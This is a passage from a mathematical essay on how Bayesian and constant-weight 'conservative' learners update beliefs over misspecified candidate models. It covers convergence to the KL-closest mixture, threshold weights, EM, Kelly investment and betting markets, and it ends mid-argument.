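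Bayesian learners have the same kind of confidence as the constant-weight learner, because both compute the probability of success using their own forecasts. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argues that Bayesian agents tend towards "supreme self-confidence" about converging to the truth, even for problems in which agents who are open-minded in a certain sense fail to converge for typical sequences of data.

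### Bayes' rule with only false candidates

Beliefs can still converge without the sub-martingale property. Under Bayes' rule (γ = 1), the log belief in A also falls on average when the belief is high, yet the Bayesian becomes certain of A. At a belief of 0.9, for example, heads raises the belief to 0.964 and tails lowers it to 0.75, and the logarithm falls by 0.015 on average.

This is easier to see from the *log odds*, the logarithm of the belief in A divided by the belief in B. Bayes' rule divides both beliefs by the same forecast probability, which cancels in the ratio. Each observation therefore adds log [ pA(x) / pB(x) ] to the log odds, regardless of the current belief. Heads adds log 3, about 1.10, and tails subtracts the same amount. The average change per toss is

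2/3 × log 3 − 1/3 × log 3 = 0.366

which is also the divergence of B minus the divergence of A, 0.384 − 0.017. The steps are independent and have the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches 0.366. The log odds grow without limit and the belief in A tends to 1. Starting from even odds, they are typically about 37 after 100 tosses, which leaves a belief in B of roughly one in 10¹⁶. The log belief hides this because it cannot rise above zero. Near certainty, a head can add almost nothing to it, while a tail can still subtract a good deal.

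The same reasoning works for any finite set with a unique closest candidate. The log odds of that candidate against any other increase on average by the difference between their divergences with each observation, so the Bayesian becomes certain of the closest candidate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the Bayesian posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the candidates, the starting beliefs and the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended such results to much larger sets of candidates, where the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest KL divergence.

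Under the constant-weight rule, the changes in the log odds depend on the current belief, so we cannot apply the law of large numbers in this way. Bervoets and colleagues state that the rule is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to altered candidates, each made of γ parts original candidate and 1 − γ parts forecast. The altered candidates therefore change whenever the forecast does. With γ = 0.1 and a belief of 0.5, the altered A and B give heads probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. The real coin, at 2/3, is closer to the altered A, and the log odds rise by 0.033 per toss on average. At a belief of 0.9, the probabilities are 0.705 and 0.655. The coin is then closer to the altered B, and the log odds fall by 0.003 per toss on average. The average change switches from positive to negative at a belief of about 0.87. Above that, the learner on average treats the tosses as evidence for B, even though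 the original A is closer to the truth than the original B. Whether this also happens arbitrarily close to certainty depends on the weight.

Bayes' rule itself can fail to converge when two candidates are exactly equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the candidates are still A and B, which both have a divergence of 0.144. Starting from even odds, the log odds equal log 3 times the excess of heads over tails. This is a symmetric random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and exceeds any limit in both directions. The belief in A therefore comes close to 1 and close to 0 infinitely often. The abstract of Berk's paper reports an example in which the posterior does not converge in any sense to a distribution over the limiting set.

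At most times, a Bayesian in this position is nearly certain of one candidate. Four more heads than tails is enough for a belief of 0.988 in A. The probability that heads or tails leads by at least four is about 76 per cent after 100 tosses and about 98 per cent after 10,000. The time each candidate spends ahead doesn't even out either. In a long run of tosses, there is roughly a 41 per cent chance that one candidate has been ahead for more than nine-tenths of the time, so even the long-run average of the belief doesn't approach a fixed value. The Bayesian's initial forecast was accurate, because a belief of 0.5 gives heads probability 1/2, but the first toss changes this to 5/8 or 3/8.

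*Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025), a piece by a statistician, calls this "Berk's paradox" and illustrates it with a fair coin and a candidate that gives heads probability 0.45. If the other candidate gives heads probability 0.55, the two are equally close to the truth. Because these candidates are more alike, each toss carries less evidence, and the belief reaches 0.9 only after a lead of 11 heads instead of two, so it wanders more slowly but does not settle.

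Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses a related case in which each candidate is a range of biases. The coin is fair, but the learner thinks it is biased towards either heads or tails, with every degree of bias equally likely. Autzen reports a result by Yang that, after very many tosses, the posterior probability of a bias towards heads is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding 0.9. With the two fixed candidates A and B, that chance approaches one half. The chances differ because the ranges include biases arbitrarily close to zero, so the learner's overall distribution for the coin's probability of heads still concentrates on 1/2.

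Autzen argues that when false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior for each ought to approach 1/2, and counts its failure to do so against the Bayesian approach to scientific inference. This argument is weaker for ranges than for fixed candidates, because a learner with ranges ends up with accurate forecasts and is misled only about which range is right. With the fixed candidates A and B, the Bayesian's forecasts are usually close to 3/4 or 1/4 even though the coin is fair.

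In the tied case, a constant weight below one tends to pull beliefs back towards one half, the belief that forecasts the fair coin exactly. With γ = 0.1 and a belief of 0.9 in A, heads raises the log odds by 0.074 and tails lowers them by 0.157, so with a fair coin they fall by 0.042 per toss on average. At a belief of 0.1, they rise by the same amount on average.

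## Finding the mixture that beliefs are pulled towards

In the coin example, the belief in A moves on average towards 5/6, although a single toss can send it either way. Every finite set of candidates produces a similar pull towards the mixture closest to the true distribution. That mixture depends only on the candidates and the true distribution, not on the weight or the starting beliefs, as long as the learner starts with some belief in every candidate.

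### The expected part of an update

The gap between the Bayesian posterior and the current belief, which γ multiplies at every update, depends on the observation. We can split it into its average under the true distribution and whatever is left:

new belief = current belief + γ × (expected posterior − current belief) + γ × (posterior − expected posterior)

The last term is noise, which averages to zero at every belief. From a belief of 0.5 in A, the expected posterior is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.583. With γ = 0.1, the expected part adds 0.0083 whether the toss lands heads or tails, while the noise adds 0.0167 after heads and subtracts 0.0333 after tails. The noise is larger on any one toss, but it largely cancels over many tosses while the expected part accumulates.

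The expected part has a simple form for any number of candidates. Write bᵢ for the belief in candidate i and pᵢ(x) for the probability it gives to observation x. The posterior for candidate i after x is bᵢ × pᵢ(x)/m(x), where m is the forecast as before. Averaging over the observations gives bᵢ × rᵢ, where

rᵢ = sum over x of p*(x) × pᵢ(x) / m(x)

is the expected likelihood ratio of candidate i against the forecast. Therefore

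expected change in bᵢ = γ × bᵢ × (rᵢ − 1)

The belief in a candidate grows on average when its expected ratio is above 1 and shrinks when that ratio is below 1. The belief-weighted average of the ratios is always 1, because the forecast is the belief-weighted average of the candidates.

| Belief in A | Expected ratio of A | Expected ratio of B | Expected change in belief in A (γ = 0.1) | KL divergence of forecast |
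|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.389 | 0.833 | +0.0117 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 1.167 | 0.833 | +0.0083 | 0.057 |
| 0.7 | 1.042 | 0.903 | +0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 5/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.992 | 1.071 | −0.0007 | 0.003 |

Bervoets and colleagues recognise this split as a Robbins–Monro algorithm, a 1951 method for finding where a function equals zero from noisy readings of it. The statisticians Martin and Ghosh had already made this connection in *Stochastic Approximation and Newton's Estimate of a Mixing Distribution* (2008). They studied Michael Newton's method for estimating the weights of a mixture, which uses the same updating formula but shrinks the updating weight over time, and derived the same expected update.

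The weight γ only scales the expected change, so Bayes' rule also pulls the belief towards 5/6. The Bayesian still becomes certain of A, because at γ = 1 each toss moves the belief so far that the noise outweighs the pull. Beliefs move towards the closest mixture on average, but whether they stay near it depends on the step size.

### Why the pull leads to the closest mixture

The KL divergence of the forecast equals a constant minus the *expected log forecast*,

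sum over x of p*(x) × log m(x)

so lowering the divergence is the same as raising this quantity. Adding a little belief in candidate i raises the expected log forecast at the rate rᵢ. The pull changes bᵢ at a speed proportional to bᵢ(rᵢ − 1). Multiplying rates by speeds and adding over the candidates gives the total rate of improvement:

sum over i of bᵢ × rᵢ × (rᵢ − 1) = sum over i of bᵢ × (rᵢ − 1)²

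The two sides are equal because the average of rᵢ − 1 under the current beliefs is zero. The right-hand side is a variance, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every candidate with positive belief has an expected ratio of 1. This is Lemma 1 of Bervoets and colleagues, who call the expected log forecast a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that always moves in one direction along a path and so limits where the path can end.

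The lemma describes a smooth path of infinitely small steps, but the constant-weight rule takes finite steps. A separate argument, which the information theorist Thomas Cover found while working on investment, shows that the expected step still improves the forecast. In *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return*, Cover (1984) reports that replacing the weights b with the expected posterior b′ raises the expected log return by at least the KL divergence D(b′ ‖ b).

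This bound has a short derivation. For each observation, the new forecast probability divided by the old one is an average of the ratios b′ᵢ/bᵢ, weighted by the Bayesian posterior after that observation. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the log of the forecast ratio is at least the posterior-weighted average of log(b′ᵢ/bᵢ). The posterior averaged over the observations is b′, so the average of this lower bound is the sum of b′ᵢ × log(b′ᵢ/bᵢ), which is D(b′ ‖ b).

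With a weight γ below 1, the expected step covers only part of the way from b to b′. The expected log forecast is concave in the beliefs, so this partial step raises it by at least γ × D(b′ ‖ b). From a belief of 0.5 with γ = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is 0.0014 and the actual gain is 0.0027. These gains apply only to the expected step, because the noise in an actual toss can push the forecast away from the truth.

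The expected change is zero whenever each candidate has either no belief or an expected ratio of 1, which can happen at points other than the closest mixture. A learner who is certain of B meets this condition, because B is then the forecast and its ratio to itself is 1. But the expected ratio of A is 2.11 there, so even a very small belief in A would grow on average. Martin (2018), in *Convergence rate for predictive recursion estimation of finite mixtures*, treats the closest mixture as the only stopping point, which is correct only when every candidate has some belief. Bervoets and colleagues list all the stopping points and prove that, when weights shrink over time, beliefs cannot converge to any except the closest mixture.

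### How to find the closest mixture

Finding the mixture means choosing the beliefs that maximise the expected log forecast, then checking that the expected ratio is 1 for every candidate in use and at most 1 for every candidate left out.

The check is enough to settle the matter. Take any other mixture and write u(x) for the probability it gives to x. Since log t is never larger than t − 1,

sum over x of p*(x) × log [ u(x) / m(x) ] ≤ sum over x of p*(x) × u(x) / m(x) − 1

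The sum on the right is an average of the expected ratios, weighted by the other mixture's weights on the candidates. If no ratio exceeds 1, the right-hand side cannot be positive, so the other mixture is no closer to the truth. If an unused candidate has a ratio above 1, moving a little belief to it would improve the forecast. Because the function is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum, so any method that keeps climbing will reach it.

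In the coin example, a belief b in A gives a forecast of heads m = 1/4 + b/2. The quantity to maximise, 2/3 × log m + 1/3 × log(1 − m), is largest at m = 2/3, so b = 5/6. Both expected ratios are then 1, as happens whenever the forecast equals p*, because each rᵢ becomes the sum of candidate i's probabilities, which is 1. Certainty of A fails the check because the expected ratio of B is then 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 1.22, which is above 1.

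If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the quantity to maximise is 0.9 × log m + 0.1 × log(1 − m), which keeps rising until m = 0.9. The forecast m cannot exceed 3/4, so the best choice is b = 1. An exact forecast would need b = 1.3, but a belief cannot exceed 1. The expected ratio of B is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the check succeeds and the closest mixture is A alone, with a divergence of 0.072.

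**Three candidates.** In Example 1 of Bervoets and colleagues, three observations are equally likely. Each candidate gives probability 1/5 to one of them, a different one for each candidate, and 2/5 to the other two. All three candidates are equally far from the truth, so Bayes' rule has no single closest candidate to settle on. Equal beliefs of 1/3 give each observation probability 1/3, which is exactly right. The pull vanishes at seven points in all:

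| Beliefs | Number of such points | KL divergence of forecast | Expected ratio of an unused candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on one candidate | 3 | 0.049 | 1.167 |
| 1/2 on each of two candidates | 3 | 0.0095 | 1.056 |
| 1/3 on each candidate | 1 | 0 | none unused |

The six points on the edges all fail the check because, at each of them, an unused candidate would gain belief on average if the learner had any belief in it. A learner who starts with positive belief in all three candidates always keeps some belief in each, so the pull leads away from the edges.

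The closest mixture can use every candidate and still forecast badly. Suppose a match ends in a win with probability 0.4, a loss with probability 0.3 and a draw with probability 0.3. One candidate gives these outcomes probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The maximum is at a belief of 9/14 in the first candidate, where both expected ratios are 1. The forecast is then 0.457, 0.343 and 0.2, and its divergence is 0.028, compared with 0.081 for the first candidate alone. The ratio of wins to losses is correct, at four to three, but every mixture gives draws a probability of 0.2 because both candidates do.

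Bervoets and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. They call a set of candidates *full* if the differences between its members span every direction in which a probability distribution can change. In a full set, any stopping point that gives every candidate positive weight forecasts the true distribution exactly. So if no mixture of a full set matches the truth, the closest one must leave out at least one candidate, as happens to B when the coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The two candidates for the match differ only in how they divide probability between wins and losses, so they are not a full set.

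### When several beliefs give the same closest mixture

The closest mixture is always unique as a distribution over observations, though more than one set of beliefs may produce it. If two different mixtures were equally close, their average would be closer than either, because the logarithm is strictly concave.

Example 3 of Bervoets and colleagues has a fair coin and three candidates, which give heads probabilities 1/4, 1/3 and 3/4. Beliefs of 0, 3/5 and 2/5 forecast heads with probability 1/2. So do beliefs of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and so does every weighted average of the two, such as 1/4, 3/10 and 9/20. These beliefs form a line segment on which the pull is zero everywhere. The pull therefore determines the forecast but not the belief in the first candidate, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

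The same thing happens whenever there are only two possible observations, there are at least three distinct candidates, and the true probability of heads is strictly between the lowest and highest probabilities the candidates give it. In general, the set of solutions is convex, as Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1997) note in *A Comparison of New and Old Algorithms for a Mixture Estimation Problem*.

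The beliefs are unique if every shift of belief between candidates changes the forecast. Martin assumes this from the start. The condition can hold only if there are no more candidates than possible observations, but having that few candidates does not guarantee uniqueness.

Bervoets and colleagues state that the beliefs that produce the mixture are unique if there are no more candidates than observations and no candidate is a mixture of the others. This condition is too weak. Suppose there are four equally likely observations and four candidates whose probabilities, in eighths, are (3, 1, 2, 2), (1, 3, 2, 2), (2, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 1, 3). None is a mixture of the others, because each gives some observation probability 3/8 and the others give it at most 2/8. But an equal mixture of the first two gives every observation its true probability of 1/4, and so does an equal mixture of the last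 two. Their theorem about a unique limit under shrinking weights still stands, because it assumes a full set with no candidate to spare, which makes the beliefs unique.

The beliefs that give the closest mixture can be unique even when one candidate is a mixture of others. In Example 2 of the same paper, the fourth candidate is an equal mixture of the second and third, so many different beliefs could produce a forecast equal to it. But the first candidate alone is the closest mixture, and the other three each have an expected ratio of 0.75, so only beliefs with all their weight on the first candidate give the closest mixture.

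### When candidates stand for hidden states

Beliefs are pulled in the same way when the candidates are labels for hidden states. They are drawn towards the point where the forecast matches the frequency of the signals, and that point may be far from certainty in the actual state.

This accounts for the limits of 7/24 and 17/24 in the earlier example of Bervoets and colleagues, where the signal "high" has probability 2/3 in the actual state. The first learner, who has the signals backwards, forecasts "high" with probability 0.9 − 0.8b when their belief in the actual state is b. This equals 2/3 when b = 7/24, whereas Bayes' rule would take the belief to 0. The second learner's forecast is 0.1 + 0.8b, which equals 2/3 when b = 17/24, whereas Bayes' rule would take the belief to 1. The two limits add up to one because the second learner's model is the first's with the labels swapped, and neither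 limit measures how strongly the signals support the actual state.

Bervoets and colleagues score the belief in the actual state by its logarithm, so a belief of 7/24 scores −1.23 and a belief of 0 scores minus infinity. They conclude that conservative updating brings the belief at least as close to the actual state as Bayes' rule does exactly when Bayes' rule fails to find that state. Conservative updating may still do no better than Bayes' rule. If "high" had probability 0.95 in the actual state, the first learner's forecast could never exceed 0.9, so the belief would be pulled to certainty of the wrong state, as it is under Bayes' rule.

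Conservative learners who know which signal favours which state can also do worse than a Bayesian, depending on how they misjudge the signal's strength. Suppose the learner slightly overstates it, thinking "high" has probability 0.7 in the actual state and 0.3 in the other. The forecast is 0.3 + 0.4b, which matches the true probability of 2/3 when b = 11/12, so the belief is pulled towards 11/12. If the learner instead understates the signal's strength, thinking the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, no forecast reaches 2/3, and the belief is pulled all the way to certainty of the actual state. A conservative learner therefore stays in doubt permanently after overstating the strength of the evidence but not after understating it, whereas a Bayesian would become certain of the actual state in both cases.

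How useful the rule is in this setting depends on how likely the learner is to have the signals backwards. Conservative updating limits the damage from that mistake, but it leaves the learner somewhat less confident in the correct state if they have only overstated the evidence.

### The same problem in investment

Bervoets and colleagues point out that choosing beliefs to maximise the expected log forecast is the same as a problem John Kelly posed in 1956. An investor divides wealth between several assets in fixed proportions and wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Each asset corresponds to a candidate, and asset i returns pᵢ(x) per unit invested when the state is x. The proportions that maximise growth are the beliefs that give the closest mixture.

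Doubling all the returns in the coin example adds the same constant to every portfolio's growth rate. Asset A then returns 1.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, and asset B does the reverse. An investor who holds only A earns a long-run growth rate of about 4.0 per cent per toss. Keeping 5/6 in A and 1/6 in B, by rebalancing after every toss, earns about 5.8 per cent. Holding some of B, the worse asset, raises the growth rate because B does well when A does badly.

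In the investment version, if an investor doesn't trade, the share of wealth in each asset after one toss equals the Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule therefore corresponds to buying and holding, which eventually leaves nearly all the wealth in the asset that has grown fastest. An investor who follows the constant-weight rule with γ = 0.1 instead trades nine-tenths of the way back to the previous proportions after each toss. This keeps some money in B long after a buy-and-hold investor has almost none there.

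Cover's algorithm replaces each portfolio with the expected proportions after one period, which are the expected Bayesian posterior. Bervoets and colleagues distinguish the algorithm from the updating rule because the algorithm requires knowing the true distribution, whereas the learner sees only one observation at a time. But on average, a Bayesian update is one step of Cover's algorithm, and a constant-weight update moves beliefs a fraction γ of that step.

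### The same step in the EM algorithm

Statisticians estimate the weights of a mixture with the *EM algorithm* (expectation–maximisation), which finds the best-fitting parameters when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the label showing which candidate produced each observation. The algorithm starts with some weights and computes the Bayesian posterior over the candidates separately for each observation. It then sets each candidate's weight to its average posterior probability, an update derived in *A fast algorithm for maximum likelihood estimation of mixture proportions* (2018), and repeats the calculation.

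If the observations occur in the true proportions, this average is the expected posterior, so the expected update at γ = 1 is one step of EM. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *EM algorithm*, Vardi and Lee proved that repeating the step leads to the mixture with the smallest KL divergence. For the coin, a belief of 0.5 in A rises to 0.583, 0.645 and 0.689 in the first three steps, and reaches 0.802 by the tenth. Close to 5/6, each step removes about 16 per cent of the remaining distance, while the expected update at γ = 0.1 removes only about 1.6 per cent.

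EM labels each observation separately, so different candidates may have produced different observations, whereas a Bayesian with two candidates assumes that one of them produced every observation. Martin and Ghosh show that the updating formula also allows for different sources, as EM does. One update gives exactly the estimate of someone who treats the mixture weights as unknown and holds a Dirichlet process prior centred on the current belief. At γ = 0.1, this prior counts for as much as nine observations. A learner with a constant weight treats the current belief as worth nine observations at every update, however many there have been, but with a weight that shrinks like 1/n, the number grows as the data accumulate.

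Helmbold and colleagues derive a version of EM with a *learning rate*, which multiplies each step by a chosen number. With one observation, their formula is the constant-weight rule, with the learning rate in place of γ. They derive the formula by maximising a straight-line approximation to the gain in log-likelihood, minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The penalty is half the sum of (new weight − old weight)² / old weight, so the same change is penalised more for a candidate with a small old weight. The smaller γ is, the more the penalty counts.

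In their experiments, learning rates above 1 made the algorithm faster than ordinary EM. That result doesn't carry over to a learner who updates after each observation. EM uses the whole sample at every step, so its steps have no noise from one observation to the next, and a larger step mostly saves time. When the learner updates on one observation at a time, a larger γ increases both the pull towards the mixture and the noise.

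## Testing whether beliefs settle on a single candidate

Under a constant weight, beliefs can settle only at certainty in one candidate. We can check whether they do with a short calculation that compares the strength of the noise with that of the pull towards the closest mixture when the learner is almost certain.

### How a rival's belief grows near certainty

Suppose the learner is almost certain of a candidate θ. The forecast is then almost the same as θ's own distribution. Take any other candidate ρ, which we can call a rival. After observation x, the updating rule multiplies the small belief in the rival by approximately 1 − γ + γ × pρ(x)/pθ(x). This factor depends on the observation but no longer on the beliefs. The average change in the logarithm of the rival's belief is therefore a fixed number, the rival's *growth rate* near θ:

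growth rate = sum over x of p*(x) × log(1 − γ + γ × pρ(x)/pθ(x))

If the growth rate is positive for at least one rival, belief in that rival grows on average whenever it is very small, so beliefs cannot settle on θ. If the growth rate is negative for every rival, beliefs in the rivals shrink on average once they are small. There is then a positive chance that they shrink to zero, so beliefs can settle on θ.

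In the coin example, when the learner is nearly certain of A, heads multiplies the belief in B by 1 − 2γ/3 and tails multiplies it by 1 + 2γ. Heads is twice as likely as tails, so the combined effect of two heads and one tail shows whether the belief in B grows or shrinks in the long run.

| Weight γ | Factor after heads | Factor after tails | Two heads and a tail | Growth rate of B near A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
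| 0.1 | 0.933 | 1.2 | 1.045 | +0.0148 |
| 0.2 | 0.867 | 1.4 | 1.052 | +0.0168 |
| 0.3 | 0.800 | 1.6 | 1.024 | +0.0079 |
| 0.4 | 0.733 | 1.8 | 0.968 | −0.0108 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.889 | −0.0393 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.333 | −0.3662 |

When the belief in B is small, it grows by about 1.5 per cent per toss at γ = 0.1, so certainty in A is unstable. At γ = 0.5, it falls by about 4 per cent per toss, so beliefs can settle on A.

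Only the closest candidate can pass this test. If θ is not the closest candidate, let the rival be the closest one, c. The lower bound on the drift that follows from concavity, with θ's distribution as the forecast, gives

growth rate of c near θ ≥ γ × [ D(p* ‖ pθ) − D(p* ‖ pc) ] > 0

So B fails the test at every weight. At γ = 0.1, a small belief in A grows by about 10 per cent per toss when the learner is nearly certain of B.

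"Closest" here means having the lowest KL divergence, and the closest candidate is not always the one with the smallest difference in probability. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, give an example in which an event has probability 0.2 and the two candidates give it 0.1 and 0.32. The first candidate is nearer to 0.2, but its divergence is 0.044, compared with 0.036 for the second. If beliefs settle at all, they settle on the second.

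### The threshold weight

The growth rate of B near A is positive when two heads and a tail multiply the belief in B by more than one:

(1 − 2γ/3)² × (1 + 2γ) > 1

Multiplying out, subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by 2γ/9 leaves

4γ² − 10γ + 3 > 0

The equation 4γ² − 10γ + 3 = 0 has the solutions 0.349 and 2.151, and only the smaller one is a possible weight. Certainty in A is therefore unstable for weights below about 0.349, and beliefs can settle on A for weights above that threshold.

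The threshold also has a meaning in terms of forecasts. The growth rate of a rival near θ is equal to

D(p* ‖ pθ) − D(p* ‖ (1 − γ)pθ + γpρ)

The second distribution is a blend of 1 − γ parts θ and γ parts rival. The rival grows exactly when this blend is closer to the truth than θ is. In the coin example, the blend gives heads a probability of 3/4 − γ/2. As γ rises from zero, the blend moves from A towards the truth and matches it at γ = 1/6, where B grows fastest. It then moves past the truth, and at γ = 0.349 it gives heads a probability of 0.576, which is as far from the truth as A is.

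Each rival has at most one threshold. Its growth rate is zero at γ = 0 and concave in γ, so once the rate falls back to zero, it is negative for all larger γ. The rate starts out positive only if the rival's expected likelihood ratio against θ is above 1, which is the same condition that showed certainty in A was not the closest mixture. At γ = 1, the growth rate is θ's divergence minus the rival's, which is negative if θ is the closest candidate. So if some mixture is closer to the truth than the closest candidate, the threshold is above 0, and if no other candidate is equally close, it is below 1. With several rivals, the threshold is the largest of their individual thresholds, because one growing rival is enough to make certainty unstable.

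The threshold depends a good deal on the true distribution. For candidates A and B it takes these values:

| True probability of heads | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 2/3 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 or more | none: beliefs settle on A at every weight |

The closer A is to the truth, the less a forecast gains from keeping some belief in B, and the smaller the weight must be to keep the learner from becoming certain of A. A learner with γ = 0.1 never settles if the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but becomes certain of A if it lands heads 74 per cent of the time.

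### From near certainty to the long run

In general, the test describes only what happens when the learner is nearly certain of one candidate, but with two candidates it also determines what happens from any starting belief.

Suppose γ is above the threshold. From any belief, a long enough run of heads has positive probability and takes the belief in A as close to 1 as we like. The learner then has a positive chance of never moving far from A again. If the belief in B recovers, the learner returns to the middle and can approach A again later. It cannot get stuck near B, because the belief in A grows on average there. With unlimited tosses, the learner eventually stays near A and becomes certain of it.

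Suppose instead that γ is below the threshold. When beliefs are close to certainty in either A or B, the belief in the other then grows on average. The beliefs therefore cannot settle on either one, and they have nowhere else to settle, so they never converge.

Bottazzi and Giachini prove both statements for a betting market that follows the same equations. Two gamblers bet against each other on a repeated event, each with a fixed opinion about its probability. Each stakes a fraction c of the amount that would make their wealth grow fastest if their opinion were right. When both use the same c, their shares of the total wealth change as the beliefs do under the constant-weight rule with γ = c, and the market price equals the rule's forecast. One gambler ends up with all the money if certainty in their opinion is stable. If neither certainty is stable, the price comes arbitrarily close to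 each gambler's opinion again and again, because each eventually has a long enough run of wins. The beliefs in the coin example therefore sometimes come very close to certainty in A or in B, but never stay there.

Their result also covers a weight exactly at the threshold, where beliefs again fail to converge. The growth rate of B near A is then zero, so when beliefs are close to certainty, the log odds behave like a random walk with no drift, much as they do for a Bayesian with two equally close candidates. *Drift criteria for persistence of discrete stochastic processes on the line* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2022) gives general conditions for whether such a process keeps returning or escapes for good, based on the average and variability of its steps far from the centre.

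It may take a very long time to tell from a learner's beliefs which side of the threshold the weight is on. At γ = 0.35, just above it, the logarithm of a small belief in B falls by only 0.00026 per toss on average, while a single toss moves it down by 0.27 or up by 0.53. The accumulated average fall takes about two million tosses to outweigh the random movement. The theorem guarantees certainty eventually, but over a few thousand tosses the beliefs at γ = 0.35 look much the same as at 0.34.

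Kets, Pennock and colleagues had earlier simulated the same market in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. When the gamblers' opinions were 0.3 and 0.8 and the true probability was 0.6, both gamblers kept some wealth over a large range of weights in their simulations, but only the one at 0.8 did at γ = 1. The test puts the threshold at a γ of about 0.85, which agrees with these results.

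### Massari's conditions

Massari generalizes the threshold to any finite number of candidates. This general version is the last of three conditions under which the learner never concentrates its belief on a single candidate.

*C1* concerns only the candidates. It requires that, for some possible true distribution, a mixture of candidates is closer to that distribution than any single candidate is. Any finite set with at least two distinct candidates satisfies *C1*, but a set that contains all its mixtures, such as every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7, does not.

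*C2* requires the actual data to be of this kind. Massari states it in terms of the long-run frequencies of the observations, which allows observations to depend on earlier ones. When almost all belief is on one candidate, each observation multiplies the belief in a rival by a factor that depends only on the outcome observed, so the order of the observations does not affect the rival's long-run growth. A coin that repeats its last result 80 per cent of the time therefore gives the same threshold as a fair coin, since both land heads half the time.

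*C3* requires γ to be below a threshold. Massari defines the threshold as the largest weight at which some blend of the closest candidate and one rival is at least as close to the truth as the closest candidate alone. This condition is equivalent to some rival having a non-negative growth rate. Massari also proves that the threshold is above zero exactly when C2 holds, so if some mixture is closer to the truth than every candidate, a sufficiently small weight always prevents certainty.

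Massari's numerical example is a fair coin with two candidates that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. The 0.4 candidate is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.087 for the other. The blend gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.3γ. For a fair coin, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth, so the threshold is where the blend reaches 0.6, at γ = 2/3. The growth rate of the belief in 0.7 gives the same threshold. Near certainty in 0.4, heads multiplies the belief in 0.7 by 1 + 0.75γ and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.5γ. The product exceeds 1 when 0.25γ > 0.375γ², or γ < 2/3.

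Massari simulates this learner with γ = 0.2 and equal starting beliefs. The forecast doesn't settle, and in most periods it is closer to 1/2 than the better candidate is. With γ = 0.8, the learner would become certain of the 0.4 candidate and keep forecasting heads with probability 0.4.

In discussing the example, Massari says that C1 and C2 hold when the true probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, but the paper's appendix gives the range as 0.4 to 0.7. The appendix is right, because any probability between the two candidates is a mixture of them. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is instead the set of forecasts that are closer to a fair coin than the better candidate is.

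The three conditions are sufficient for beliefs not to concentrate. Massari uses them to compare the learner's accuracy and wealth with a Bayesian's, but does not prove that beliefs converge when the weight is above the threshold. Bottazzi and Giachini's result supplies that proof for two candidates.

### When the closest mixture is a single candidate

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The expected likelihood ratio of B against A is then 0.6. Since log(1 + u) is never larger than u,

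growth rate of B near A ≤ γ × (0.6 − 1) = −0.4γ

This is negative at every weight, so there is no threshold. At γ = 0.1, once the belief in B is small, it falls by a little over 4 per cent per toss.

For this coin, the belief in A has a positive limit by the earlier sub-martingale argument, and that limit can only be certainty. The same holds for any finite number of candidates whenever the closest mixture is a single candidate. Kets and colleagues prove the same result for two gamblers whose opinions lie on the same side of the truth, by showing that the less accurate gambler's wealth falls on average in every round.

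With two candidates, there are three possible outcomes.

| Closest mixture | Weight | Beliefs in the long run | Example with candidates A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate alone | Any | Certain of that candidate | Heads 0.9, any γ |
| A real mixture | Above the threshold | Certain of the closest candidate | Heads 2/3, γ = 0.5 |
| A real mixture | At or below the threshold | Never settle | Heads 2/3, γ = 0.1 |

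Bayes' rule uses the largest weight in the range, so whenever one candidate is strictly closest to the truth, a Bayesian ends up certain of that candidate. This agrees with Berk's theorem.

### Three or more candidates

The first row of the table holds for any number of candidates, and so does the last row for weights below the threshold, by Massari's proof. It is less clear whether the middle row does. If the closest candidate passes the test, the learner may become certain of it. This will happen if the learner's belief in that candidate keeps returning to some fixed level above zero, since each return is another chance to become certain. But the test does not rule out the other candidates together driving that belief to zero first.

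The test also does not show which candidates keep positive probability when beliefs do not settle on one. Bervoets and colleagues note that the existing theorems on misspecified learning mainly concern whether certainty is stable, and help little with beliefs that stay spread over several candidates.

If there are only two possible observations, concavity settles most of this. Kets and colleagues added a gambler with an opinion of 0.5 to the two at 0.3 and 0.8, with the true probability still 0.6. The middle opinion is a mixture of the other two, made of 0.6 parts of the lowest and 0.4 parts of the highest. Consider the quantity

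log(belief in 0.5) − 0.6 × log(belief in 0.3) − 0.4 × log(belief in 0.8)

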